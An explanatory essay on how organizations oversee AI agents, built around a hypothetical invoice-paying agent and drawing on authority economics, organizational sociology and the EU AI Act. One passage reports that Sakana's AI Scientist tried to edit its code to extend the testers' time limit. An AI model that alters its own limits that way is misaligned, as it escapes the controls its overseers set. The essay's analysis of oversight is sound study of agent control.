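# Who inside an organization actually oversees its AI agents

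## What overseeing an AI agent involves and who might do it

Human oversight of AI means that people supervise an AI system and can step in when it goes wrong. Aviation, nuclear power and factory automation have long relied on similar arrangements. Offices now need them too, because organizations have begun to hand work to AI agents, which are systems that receive a goal and take actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or changing records. The organization that uses an agent in its own work is the deployer, and the company that built the agent is the vendor. Deployers usually name an overseer to watch the agent and intervene. Whether the overseer can stop or change anything depends on who in the organization holds which controls, and on what the overseer knows, sees and has time to do.

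### What an agent does that other software does not

An AI agent takes actions, whereas a chatbot answers questions and a scoring tool produces a number, such as the probability that a brain scan shows a bleed, and leaves a doctor to decide what to do about it. There is no agreed definition of an agent, but the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says that agents usually plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, toward a goal that a user sets. A language model interprets the goal and makes a plan, which other software carries out by calling tools such as a database, a web browser or a bank's payment system.

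IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent can choose its own steps, which depends on its instructions and on how much people take part. An agent that can move money can do a great deal of damage even if it follows a fixed procedure and so has little autonomy.

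In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that users give an agent discretion as well as action, because the agent decides how to do the task it performs. It can make mistakes both in turning the user's goal into a plan and in carrying out the plan, so an overseer has to check its actions as well as its outputs. Passi and Singh give the example of The AI Scientist, a system for automating research that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When experiments ran past the testers' time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster. Anyone who read only the final result would have missed this. In the biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork, an agent used one fly to represent the whole group, yet the averages it produced were within the accepted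 range.

Checking an agent's actions takes much more work than checking its answer. Passi and Singh describe a run of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, on a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The answer was two city names, but the agents exchanged 90 messages to reach it, and the log was 7,230 words long.

### An agent that pays invoices

An imaginary wholesaler with 200 employees lets an agent pay its suppliers. The agent reads each invoice that arrives by email, finds the supplier in the accounts, records the invoice and pays it when it falls due. The firm's permission settings, the standing rules for which actions an agent may take without asking, allow it to make payments of up to $5,000 to known suppliers. For any larger payment, the agent sends the finance manager a permission prompt, a request to approve or refuse that one payment.

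Most of this already exists. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes an agent in the accounting product Business Central that monitors a mailbox, extracts the details of each invoice, identifies the supplier and drafts an entry for people titled "agent supervisor" to review. If it cannot identify the supplier with confidence, it stops and asks. It can create a record for a new supplier, but the record stays blocked until a person unblocks it, because firms usually confirm a new supplier's bank details by telephone first. Microsoft's agent does not make payments. A closer precedent for that step is the payroll agent that IMDA describes at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director authorizes the agent to use specific employee records and transfer up to a set amount, and the hardware blocks any action outside those terms.

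### Where a person can step in

The earliest opportunity to oversee an agent comes before it starts, when someone sets its task and permissions. This step also has the widest reach, because the settings determine what the agent will later ask people about. For example, according to IMDA, CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, reads files without asking by default but needs approval to edit them or run a system command. Approval to edit lasts for the session, while approval to run a command is permanent for the project or the command. An engineer who approves a command has therefore changed the permission settings, perhaps without realizing it.

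Next, a person can approve a plan. The agent lists the steps it intends to take, and IMDA suggests letting the person edit the list, which is often more productive than a plain yes or no. During the run, a person can approve individual actions. IMDA recommends reserving this for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible (such as payments) or unusual for the agent, plus any that users add. A person can also interrupt the agent without being prompted, if they are watching and can follow what it is doing in real time.

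Reviewing results after an agent has run suits mistakes that people can reverse, such as a wrong password reset, but a payment to a fraudster has to be caught sooner. Dayos, an automation company in Singapore, lets an agent resolve about 60% of its internal IT requests by itself, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the fix first, and the agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Finally, someone can shut the agent down, revoke its credentials or withdraw it from use.

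These arrangements are commonly called "human in the loop", where a person must approve an action or decision before it takes effect, and "human on the loop", where the system acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt. IMDA lists four levels of human involvement, ranging from the first arrangement to the second. A person approves every action, approves significant steps such as any payment, approves only critical steps such as payments above a set amount, or just observes, perhaps with an audit afterwards. Most deployments mix these levels. At the wholesaler, the finance manager is in the loop for a $6,000 payment, but a $4,000 payment has a human on the loop only if somebody is watching when it goes out.

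### Who holds each control

The wholesaler has named its senior bookkeeper as the agent's overseer. The controls, however, are spread over seven parties.

| Point of intervention | Who holds it at the wholesaler |
|---|---|
| Setting the task and permissions | The chief financial officer decides that the agent may pay suppliers at all. The finance manager chooses the $5,000 limit. The IT administrator enters it and gives the agent its access. |
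| Approving a plan | The accounts clerk, who uses the agent day to day, checks the weekly list of payments due. |
| Approving single actions | The finance manager approves payments above $5,000. The bookkeeper unblocks new suppliers. |
| Interrupting | The clerk or the bookkeeper can put an invoice on hold. Only the IT administrator can pause the agent. |
| Reviewing results | The bookkeeper compares payments with the bank statement. The compliance officer tests a sample each quarter. |
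| Shutting down or withdrawing | The IT administrator can switch the agent off. The chief financial officer can end its use. The vendor can change or discontinue the product. |

Some of this division is deliberate. Accountants insist on the segregation of duties, so that whoever sets up a payee does not also approve the payment. According to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*, COSO, a US body that issues guidance on companies' internal controls, has extended the principle to generative AI by advising firms to match review, approval and segregation of duties to the risk of each use.

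The software determines other parts of the division of oversight work. Microsoft's *Set up Payables Agent* describes two kinds of access, one of which an administrator gives to each user. Some users can configure the agent, which includes switching it on and off. Others can only review and confirm the steps in its tasks. An agent supervisor with only this second kind of access can correct every draft but can't switch the agent off. Whoever configures the agent also uses a checkbox to choose whether someone must review incoming emails before it drafts invoices from them.

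The vendor has made some choices before any of these people get involved. Microsoft sets the agent's default permissions, which customers can copy and adapt but cannot edit directly. The product does not check invoices against purchase orders and has no anomaly detection, so a person has to spot unusual invoices without its help. Microsoft advises customers to always review drafts before approving them. It also plans to eventually make some steps of the process optional, and each customer's configuration will then determine whether those steps happen.

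Splitting oversight this way is not necessarily a fault. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that is often distributed, and divides it into three layers. Real-time oversight corrects or halts single outputs. Systemic oversight looks at patterns over many cases and leads to changes in the system or the work around it. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. At the wholesaler, the bookkeeper does real-time oversight, the finance manager and the IT administrator could do systemic oversight, and the compliance officer does compliance oversight. One person may fill several roles. A radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool and overrides its mistakes, for example, is both user and overseer. The risk of splitting oversight is that everyone assumes someone else is looking. When Gaube and colleagues applied their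 framework to a hiring example, they found this risk with only two formally designated overseers.

### What an overseer needs

Passi and Singh divide effective oversight into four components. Knowledge is an adequate understanding of what the agent can and cannot do and how it tends to fail. Observation means seeing and interpreting the agent's intermediate steps, assumptions and tool use as well as the result. Control is the ability to direct the work, for example by limiting the agent's tools and data or forbidding some actions. Intervention means pausing, redirecting or shutting down the agent, or undoing its work, soon enough to matter. Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button does little for someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Yet in the products Passi and Singh examined, vendors concentrated on intervention and sometimes control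 and neglected the rest, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent did.

An earlier set of conditions applies to AI systems in general. An overseer is effective, according to Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, if and only if four things hold:

- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button is only a "pseudo-option", and so is an objection that the organization ignores by default. An unattractive option, such as halting a whole production line, is still a real one.
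- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
- Self-control: the person can choose a course of action and follow through. Someone whose mind has wandered after hours of watching driverless cars do nothing unusual has lost it.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk. A racist overseer of a university admissions system might have ample power and knowledge and use both to mark down applicants of color.

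The two accounts partly overlap. In Sterz and colleagues' account, epistemic access covers what Passi and Singh divide into knowledge and observation, and causal power covers what they divide into control and intervention. The finer division is useful for agents because a bookkeeper can learn from training how such systems fail, but needs a readable record to see what a particular agent did that morning. Sterz and colleagues also require attention and motivation, which are not among Passi and Singh's four components. Passi and Singh say deployers must supply the overseer's time, training and authority, and should specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials, demand a rerun or contest a result.

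Sterz and colleagues also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for preventing a harm, so an overseer who lacks any of them is not responsible in that sense, whatever the job description may imply. They do not offer this as a legal test. Such an overseer may still get the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls someone who is blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent a "moral crumple zone." Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is sufficient, because it varies with the setting, so their conditions are better for finding what an overseer lacks than for certifying that an overseer has enough.

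At the wholesaler, no single person meets all the conditions for overseeing every payment. The bookkeeper knows the suppliers and would recognize a strange bank account, but cannot pause the agent. The IT administrator can switch it off in a minute but does not know which invoices look wrong. The finance manager has full authority over large payments but sees only a one-line summary of each. The firm therefore depends on how quickly the bookkeeper can reach the administrator when a payment looks wrong.

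Even an overseer who has the right controls may not use them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss problems it fails to flag. This bias grows with the machine's reliability, since an overseer who has seen months of correct invoices can reasonably turn to other work. Deference is broader and means going along with the system's output, whether from trust, habit, lack of time or fear of blame. Sterz and colleagues list several pressures to defer that don't depend on trusting the machine. The overseer may have only seconds to respond, or may hold a second job whose targets conflict with those of oversight. An override is any act of rejecting, reversing or replacing what the system decided or did. An overseer who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand because they lack a good explanation for overriding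 it.

The difference affects what a deployer should do. IMDA recommends tracking how often people override an agent and how long they take to respond, because few overrides and quick responses may indicate rubber-stamping. But a very accurate agent would also have a low override rate. And a course on automation bias will not help if the bookkeeper is passing suspicious invoices to avoid the hour of paperwork that each objection requires.

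## Theories of authority: why the named overseer may not be in control

An overseer like the wholesaler's bookkeeper may have the right to intervene but lack the knowledge or time to use it. Economists and sociologists have studied the same problem for decades in companies, government offices and the US space program, with human subordinates instead of AI agents. They agree that a person can keep the right to decide while someone else makes the decisions, but they disagree about who makes them.

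### A model of formal and real authority

The best-known economic account is Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). Formal authority is the recognized right to decide, and real authority is effective control over decisions. In their model, a principal, such as a chief executive, hires a subordinate to find a project and carry it out. The projects look alike until somebody investigates them, and some are so harmful that neither person would choose a project at random.

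Both of them investigate. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. Whoever fails learns nothing. What happens next depends on who knows what:

- If the principal knows (probability E), she chooses the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate recommends.
- If only the subordinate knows (probability (1 − E)e), he recommends the project he likes best. She approves it, because she would do worse by choosing blind.
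- If neither knows, nothing goes ahead.

The subordinate's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − E)e, even though the principal could overrule him at any time. Her expected payoff is:

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

B is the profit from the project she likes best. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the share of that profit she would get on average from the project he likes best, so it measures how far their interests agree. The last term, g(E), is the time and effort she spends to become informed, and it rises more and more steeply as E approaches certainty.

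Suppose B is 100, E is 0.1, e is 0.9 and α is 0.8. The subordinate's choice prevails 81% of the time. The principal's payoff before costs is 74.8, and only 10 of that comes from decisions she makes herself.

Each extra unit of E is worth (1 − αe)B to her, and she stops checking when the effort of doing more outweighs that value. With the numbers above, one more percentage point of E is worth 0.28. With a better subordinate, for whom e is 0.99 and α is 0.98, it is worth 0.03. A principal with an excellent subordinate therefore has good reason to check very little. This explains much of what looks like automation bias without assuming that anyone is careless. But it does assume that she knows α, which she learns mostly by checking. A bookkeeper who stopped checking in March has no way of noticing that a software update in June made the agent worse.

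Aghion and Tirole identify several other conditions that shift real authority to the subordinate. A principal with many subordinates finds it harder to attend to each. The principal also checks urgent decisions less thoroughly, and approves them without looking if α is high enough. When several co-owners share the profit, each gets only a fraction of the benefit of a check and is tempted to leave the checking to the others. The same temptation applies at the wholesaler, which divides control of its agent among seven parties.

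In the basic version of the model, the uninformed principal approves everything because any serious proposal at least does her no harm. A fraudulent invoice would harm her, and Aghion and Tirole show that in such a case she can still use her formal authority by withholding approval until the subordinate discloses information that rules out the harmful project. The information has to be "hard", meaning that she can verify it instantly, without effort or expense. A signed delivery note attached to the invoice comes close to this standard, but the agent's own statement that it has verified the supplier does not. The finance manager, who sees a one-line summary of each large payment, could recover some control by refusing any payment that arrives without its documents.

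### Where the analogy with software strains

A human subordinate recommends the wrong project because he gains from it, through a perk, a better career or less work. It is less clear what an invoice agent would gain. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) accepts the economists' vocabulary of delegation for AI agents but questions its assumption that the subordinate has interests of its own. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, although they can still behave in ways their users do not want. It expects this to change once agents routinely act for other people and firms, whose aims the deployer may not know.

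*The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) goes further, arguing that an agent pursues whatever objective somebody configured and has no interest in gaining authority for its own sake. On this view, replacing a subordinate with software still leaves a gap between the right to command and actual control, but the control now lies with whoever designs and configures the agent. This goes too far if it implies that configurers always get what they intended, since training can leave an agent with tendencies that nobody chose. But much of what looks like an agent's own interests does trace back to people. If the finance manager instructs the agent to capture early-payment discounts, it will lean toward paying quickly. If the vendor tunes the product to interrupt users less often, it will ask about fewer doubtful invoices.

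In the model's terms, these people set α. Aghion and Tirole treat α as fixed but note that a principal might raise it through recruitment, training or rules that restrict what the subordinate may do. For an AI agent, the equivalents are the vendor's training and the deployer's instructions and permission settings. The bookkeeper controls none of these, so when the bookkeeper and the agent disagree, the bookkeeper's real disagreement is often with the finance manager or the vendor.

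The analogy also fails when it comes to effort. In the model, a subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him puts less work into finding good projects, so a boss who is too busy to interfere loses control but gets more initiative in return. Aghion and Tirole even conclude that a firm should always give a supervisor somewhat more subordinates than would be profitable if their effort stayed constant. This argument for leaving employees alone does not apply to an invoice agent, which reads the thousandth invoice the same way whether or not anybody will check it. A deployer that overloads its reviewer loses control and gets no extra initiative from the agent.

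A manager can talk to an employee to find out whether they have understood the purpose of a task. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* argues that people pick up the reasons behind a task from colleagues, but an agent needs them spelled out in advance, in a form the principal can inspect later. Whoever writes those instructions gains influence that doesn't appear on an organization chart.

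### Who chooses what the reviewer sees

Managers can also lose real authority by choosing from someone else's list of options. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to AI systems that advise managers, and argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. A payments reviewer can lose real authority in the same way if someone else selects which payments they review.

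Suppose the wholesaler's agent makes 200 payments a day, four of them harmful. The bookkeeper has 60 minutes a day for checking and needs 3 minutes per payment, so she can check 20. Each check detects a harmful payment half the time. If she picks the 20 at random, they will include 0.4 harmful payments on average, and she will catch 0.2 a day, or one per five-day week.

Now suppose somebody writes a rule that sends the bookkeeper 20 suspicious-looking payments, including three of the four harmful ones. With the same hour and the same skill, the bookkeeper catches an average of 1.5 harmful payments a day.

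| How the firm selects payments for review | Harmful payments reviewed per day | Harmful payments caught per day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 at random | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 20 at random, by a reviewer who never misses | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 40 at random, by a reviewer who never misses | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 20 by a good rule | 3 | 1.5 |
| The 20 largest, when all the harmful ones are small | 0 | 0 |

In the model, the good rule raises the chance that the bookkeeper knows about any given harmful payment from 5% to 37.5%, without any extra effort by the bookkeeper. Doubling the bookkeeper's time and making the bookkeeper infallible would together achieve about half as much. A bad rule is worse than no rule, and the wholesaler's actual rule, which refers payments above $5,000, will catch nothing if fraudsters send invoices for $4,900. Whoever writes the rule therefore matters more than the reviewer. That may be the finance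 manager who picked a threshold, the vendor that supplied a default, or the agent itself, if it refers only the invoices it is unsure about. In that last case, the bookkeeper never sees the mistakes the agent makes with confidence.

The arithmetic assumes that somebody knows what a harmful payment looks like, and that the bookkeeper is as alert to the 20 selected payments as to a random 20. Even the good rule lets 2.5 harmful payments through each day, and these failures go unnoticed because the bookkeeper never sees the kind of payment the rule misses. If two of the 20 were picked at random, the bookkeeper would catch about 0.15 fewer harmful payments a day, but the firm would get its only regular look at the other 180.

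### Why approving can be the sensible choice

A reviewer who does see a doubtful payment may still approve it, because refusing takes time and needs a justification, while approving needs neither. Let p be the probability that the payment is harmful, q the probability that somebody traces a harmful payment back to the reviewer, L what that would cost the reviewer personally, and r the cost to the reviewer of refusing. The expected cost of approving is p × q × L, and the cost of refusing is r. A reviewer who considers only these costs will refuse when

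p × q × L > r

Suppose refusing a payment takes the bookkeeper an hour. If a harmful payment goes through, there is a 50% chance that someone traces it back to the bookkeeper, who then spends five hours explaining it. Refusing then makes sense for the bookkeeper only if the payment is more than 40% likely to be harmful. But if the firm would lose $4,000 on a harmful payment and an hour of the bookkeeper's time costs $40, the firm should want a refusal whenever the probability exceeds 1%. Even a bookkeeper who is neither lazy nor deceived by the machine will therefore approve payments between 1% and 40% that the firm would want refused.

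The firm can narrow this gap in two ways. If it replaces the hour of paperwork with a 3-minute form, the bookkeeper's threshold falls to 2%. To reach the same threshold by punishing mistakes, it would have to raise the bookkeeper's penalty for each traced error from five hours to 100, and the bookkeeper would still spend an hour on every false alarm. Making refusal quicker is the better policy, at least when a reviewer is reluctant because of the time it takes, but it will not help when the reviewer sincerely believes the payment is fine.

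People behaved much like this long before AI. In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, Crozier describes supervisors in a French clerical agency who preferred routine, inadequate decisions to hostile relationships and the risk of failure.

A similar calculation applies after the agent has acted. Aghion and Tirole consider a principal who lets the subordinate go ahead and can reverse the decision later, but loses something by doing so. She steps in only when she would gain more than she loses. A bookkeeper who notices a mistaken $60 payment will sensibly let it go if recovering it would take two hours of writing letters to a bank.

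### What sociologists found in other organizations

Economists explain a single reviewer's decision well but say less about how an organization settles into a pattern of control that nobody planned. Crozier's explanation starts from uncertainty. In the two French organizations he studied, rules prescribed almost everything that employees did. People who handled the few matters that rules could not settle gained power, sometimes despite their low rank, and experts were strongest where the organization regulated everyone else most tightly. The right to make rules moved upward to people with no firsthand knowledge of the problems. Lower supervisors who were left with little influence withdrew from the job. They rarely held strong opinions and took no pride in any part of their work.

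At the wholesaler, the main remaining uncertainty is why the agent sometimes behaves oddly and how to make it stop. Crozier's account implies that power will go to the IT administrator or the vendor's support engineers, and that a bookkeeper who can only confirm steps will lose interest. It also implies that the firm will respond to a bad payment by adding another approval rule, since in his "vicious circle" the failure of a rule creates pressure for a more complete one. More rules would make everyone more dependent on these specialists.

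*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) looks at people who deal with the public, such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers. They have considerable discretion and far too many cases, so they sort people into types and develop shortcuts. Lipsky argues that these decisions and routines effectively become the policy, whatever the legislature or the head office intended. For example, a bookkeeper with 200 payments to watch might approve every supplier the firm has paid for years without opening the invoice, and that habit would then be the firm's payment policy.

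*Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* objects that Lipsky gives too little attention to the discretion of managers, who influence how much discretion front-line staff have. The objection is stronger for AI agents than for welfare offices, because a welfare worker meets every client, while a bookkeeper overseeing an agent sees only the payments that the agent's settings refer to them. Lipsky wrote in 1980 that society was not ready to hand discretionary decisions about people to machines. Where an agent takes over the routine cases, the clerk has discretion only over the remaining cases, and the manager decides which cases those are.

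Neither account explains why a firm would appoint an overseer who has so little control. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organizations adopt offices and procedures that law, the professions and public opinion regard as proper, because doing so brings legitimacy and resources whether or not it helps the work. Close inspection would then only expose how badly the official structure fits what people do, so organizations let official procedure and daily practice diverge, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. They also avoid data that would reveal performance. Hospitals, for example, try to ignore cure rates. Inspection becomes ceremonial, and everyone assumes that everyone else is acting competently and in good faith.

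A decoupled wholesaler would name an overseer because its auditors and customers expect one. It would count the reviews the bookkeeper completes but not the harmful payments the bookkeeper misses. Meyer and Rowan do not regard this as fraud, and note that committed staff often make things work informally outside the official structure. They expect less decoupling where outsiders can easily judge the output. It should therefore be weaker for an agent that pays invoices, since unpaid suppliers complain, than for one that drafts staff appraisals.

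NASA's space shuttle program shows that oversight can also fail when people take it seriously. *Challenger* was lost in 1986 because of eroded seals called O-rings, and *Columbia* in 2003 because a piece of foam struck it. Engineers had known about both problems for years. Vaughan's *System Effects* describes how they came to accept these problems, a process she calls the normalization of deviance. Some warning signs were mixed, because a flight with damage was followed by one with little or none. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed unlikely to recur. Eventually the damage became so frequent that it looked like normal operation. Every safe return strengthened the belief that the shuttle could fly with these flaws, and staff who had followed all the rules felt they had done everything possible.

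NASA had an open, adversarial four-tier review to catch such errors, but the reviewers depended on the project engineers for their information, so they ratified the engineers' conclusions. The organization's structure, rather than deliberate concealment, obscured the seriousness of the problem from the people responsible for oversight, which Vaughan calls "structural secrecy." An outside safety panel was independent but visited infrequently, and it heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had defined it as serious. The wholesaler's bookkeeper is in a similar position if the firm's rule refers only payments that the finance manager or the agent has already identified as suspicious.

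Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that blaming the nearest operator for a failure protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank. Operators inferred it from another tank, which misled them, and they shut off pumps that they should have left running. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble. In aviation, certification standards count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, it counts as the pilot's failure, even if years of automated flying have eroded the pilot's skill. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out this danger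 of losing skill through automation in 1983.

Elish doesn't claim that this always happens. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses after technicians typed commands too quickly, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. The technicians couldn't see that the machine had malfunctioned, it had clearly not performed as designed, and investigators had spent months on the case before it became public. Blame is thus most likely to fall on a reviewer when the news breaks fast and the software met its specification. A permission prompt adds to this risk because it records who clicked "approve".

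### Telling the accounts apart

More than one of these accounts can be true of the same organization. After *Challenger*, a presidential commission told NASA to create an independent safety office with direct authority over all safety work. NASA created the office without that authority, and Vaughan reports that local safety offices still got their funding from the activities they oversaw. This resembles Meyer and Rowan's decoupling more than honest engineers getting used to damaged seals.

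The accounts conflict over what would fix the problem. If Aghion and Tirole are right, a reviewer with more time or better information will regain control. Meyer and Rowan's account implies that extra time will make little difference, because nobody wanted the review to find anything. Vaughan's reviewers wanted to find problems, but would have needed information from somebody other than the people they were reviewing. A firm could use some fairly simple tests to distinguish between these possibilities.

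| Test at the wholesaler | One possible result | Another possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Give the bookkeeper a second hour a day | Catches rise, so time was the constraint (Aghion and Tirole; Lipsky) | Catches stay flat, because the review is ceremonial (Meyer and Rowan) or others filter what the bookkeeper sees (Vaughan) |
| Show reviewers errors that the firm treated as serious a year ago | They still call them serious, and had stopped looking because looking rarely paid (Aghion and Tirole) | They now call them normal (Vaughan) |
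| Offer managers a monthly count of harmful payments missed | They use it to change the rule (Aghion and Tirole) | They decline it or leave it unread (Meyer and Rowan) |
| Tighten the approval rules | Clerks and the bookkeeper invent new shortcuts (Lipsky) | Everyone turns to the IT administrator for help (Crozier) |
| After a loss, compare who controlled the payment with who took the blame | They match | The blame falls on whoever clicked last (Elish) |

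Counting overrides would reveal very little about who is in control. A low rate can mean either that the agent is good or that its overseer is rubber-stamping, but it can also have other causes. Aghion and Tirole point out that a boss may deliberately stay out of minor matters to encourage her staff, and that a subordinate who expects a refusal may never make the proposal. Permission settings also reduce overrides, since a blocked action never reaches anyone who could refuse it. Besides counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, Aghion and Tirole suggest asking whom the decisions benefit and whose favor people in the organization seek. At the wholesaler, a researcher could start by noting whom people phone when an invoice gets stuck.

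## What laws, company policies and surveys say about who oversees agents

Laws, company policies and surveys are easier to collect than evidence of what people do when, for example, an invoice gets stuck. But a law shows only what its drafters wanted. Because most firms know which answers sound responsible, their policies and survey answers show how they describe themselves, which may differ from what they do.

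### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has no legal category for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act treats an agent like any other AI system, so the rules that apply depend on what the agent does and whose rights it affects. The Act's oversight duties cover only uses it classes as high-risk. An agent that screens and ranks job applicants is high-risk, but a coding agent usually is not. An agent that processes invoices and triggers payments becomes high-risk only if it also assesses creditworthiness.

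These duties therefore don't cover the wholesaler's payments agent, however much money it could lose. But suppose the wholesaler is in the EU and also buys a recruitment agent, which ranks applicants and drafts rejection emails. The wholesaler names a human resources (HR) officer to oversee this agent.

The Act splits the duties between the deployer and the vendor, which it calls the "provider." According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the vendor must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The vendor can build safeguards into the product, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. It must also enable the overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

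- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop

The requirement on automation bias is weak. A paragraph in the manual might be enough to make the HR officer aware that people rely too much on machines, but knowing this does not stop people from doing it.

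Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorized people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The deployer's main duty, under Article 26(2), is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, as the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out. Sterz and colleagues read this as requiring two of their four conditions for effective oversight, epistemic access and causal power. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. An employer must tell the affected workers before using such a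 system at work. Article 26(3) otherwise leaves the deployer free to organize its own resources, so the wholesaler can choose a junior HR officer or a director. No clause sets a minimum number of hours for oversight.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, but the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives December 2, 2027 for those uses and August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the heavy compliance burden to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, by the law firm Steptoe, says the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Articles 14 and 26. The wording of Article 26(2) has not changed,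 according to the July 2026 text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

The same amendments softened a duty that covers every deployer, including one with only a payments agent. Firms previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI. They now have to take measures to help staff develop that literacy. This gives the wholesaler's bookkeeper a claim to some training, but it doesn't require the wholesaler to let the bookkeeper pause the agent.

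### When a person's involvement counts

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU law, already applies to the recruitment agent. Its Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions such as consent, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) explains how the word "solely" limits this right. If software recommends which students a university should admit and an employee makes the final decision, the process falls outside Article 22. Deployers thus have a legal reason to give a person the final decision, whether or not that person changes anything.

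EU data protection regulators tried to close this gap in 2017 with guidance that says oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture." If the HR officer releases each batch of rejections without opening an application, a regulator could conclude that the agent made the decisions alone. The firm could defend itself better with applications the officer read and rankings the officer changed than with the officer's job title.

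Laux considers the AI Act an improvement because it covers systems that only make recommendations and requires more than nominal human involvement. But its high-risk classification excludes many systems, and neither law gives the payments bookkeeper a right to stop a doubtful transfer to another company.

### Whether oversight rules protect anyone

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be meaningful. Green argues that all three approaches assume without examination that people can oversee algorithms effectively, when the evidence suggests they mostly cannot.

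Green argues that such policies do harm as well as failing to help. Suppose critics object to a government agency's plan to use a faulty tool for deciding who gets a benefit, and the agency replies that an official will make every final decision. That reply makes the tool look acceptable, although the official may be unable to spot its errors, and it diverts attention from whether the agency should use the tool at all. Green would require agencies to justify the tool and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both to public review before adoption. Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on constitutional law, similarly warns that the human safeguards in the AI Act and the GDPR may provide only the appearance of oversight.

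Article 26(2) answers part of this objection. It specifies what the deployer must give the overseer, whereas many rules only require a person to be present. A firm would break it by naming someone with no power to reject a ranking. But an HR officer with full power to override the agent will still approve a bad ranking if they can't tell it from a good one. Laux, who is more hopeful than Green about oversight, accepts that the Act gives little guidance on what competence means and that overseers may have bad incentives. Laux proposes designing the role on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail, for instance by limiting their terms, making them justify decisions, and having several people decide together.

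It is uncertain how far Green's conclusion applies to companies' agents, because the 41 policies concern governments and the evidence on human ability comes largely from people judging predictions, not following an agent through a long task. Laux notes that researchers still dispute the evidence on biases such as over-reliance. The experiments in the following sections, including an EU study of 1,400 professionals, are better evidence on these biases than any policy text.

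Authority is also hard to verify from outside. Laux gives an example in a February 2026 podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute. A developer supplies a hiring system with a fairness rule requiring the group with the lower selection rate to have at least 80% of the other group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system recommends inviting four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the overseer flags the list, but a supervisor says that three and four are roughly the same.

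Article 14 would require the vendor to make an override technically possible here, but it would leave the supervisor's reaction to the deployer. The firm could claim that its overseer had authority, since nobody prevented the objection, but in Aghion and Tirole's terms the supervisor had the real authority.

### How well the rules fit agents

Legislators designed the Act before agents were in wide use. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that Article 14 assumes people can understand what a system is doing in real time and can halt or reverse it. An agent may act too quickly for that, or take steps that nobody can undo. The HR officer can stop the recruitment agent after noticing a mistake, but cannot recall any rejection emails it has already sent. Gardhouse and colleagues also object that an automatic kill switch works only if somebody foresaw the events that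 should trigger it. A person with a stop button can respond to an unforeseen event, but only if they notice it in time.

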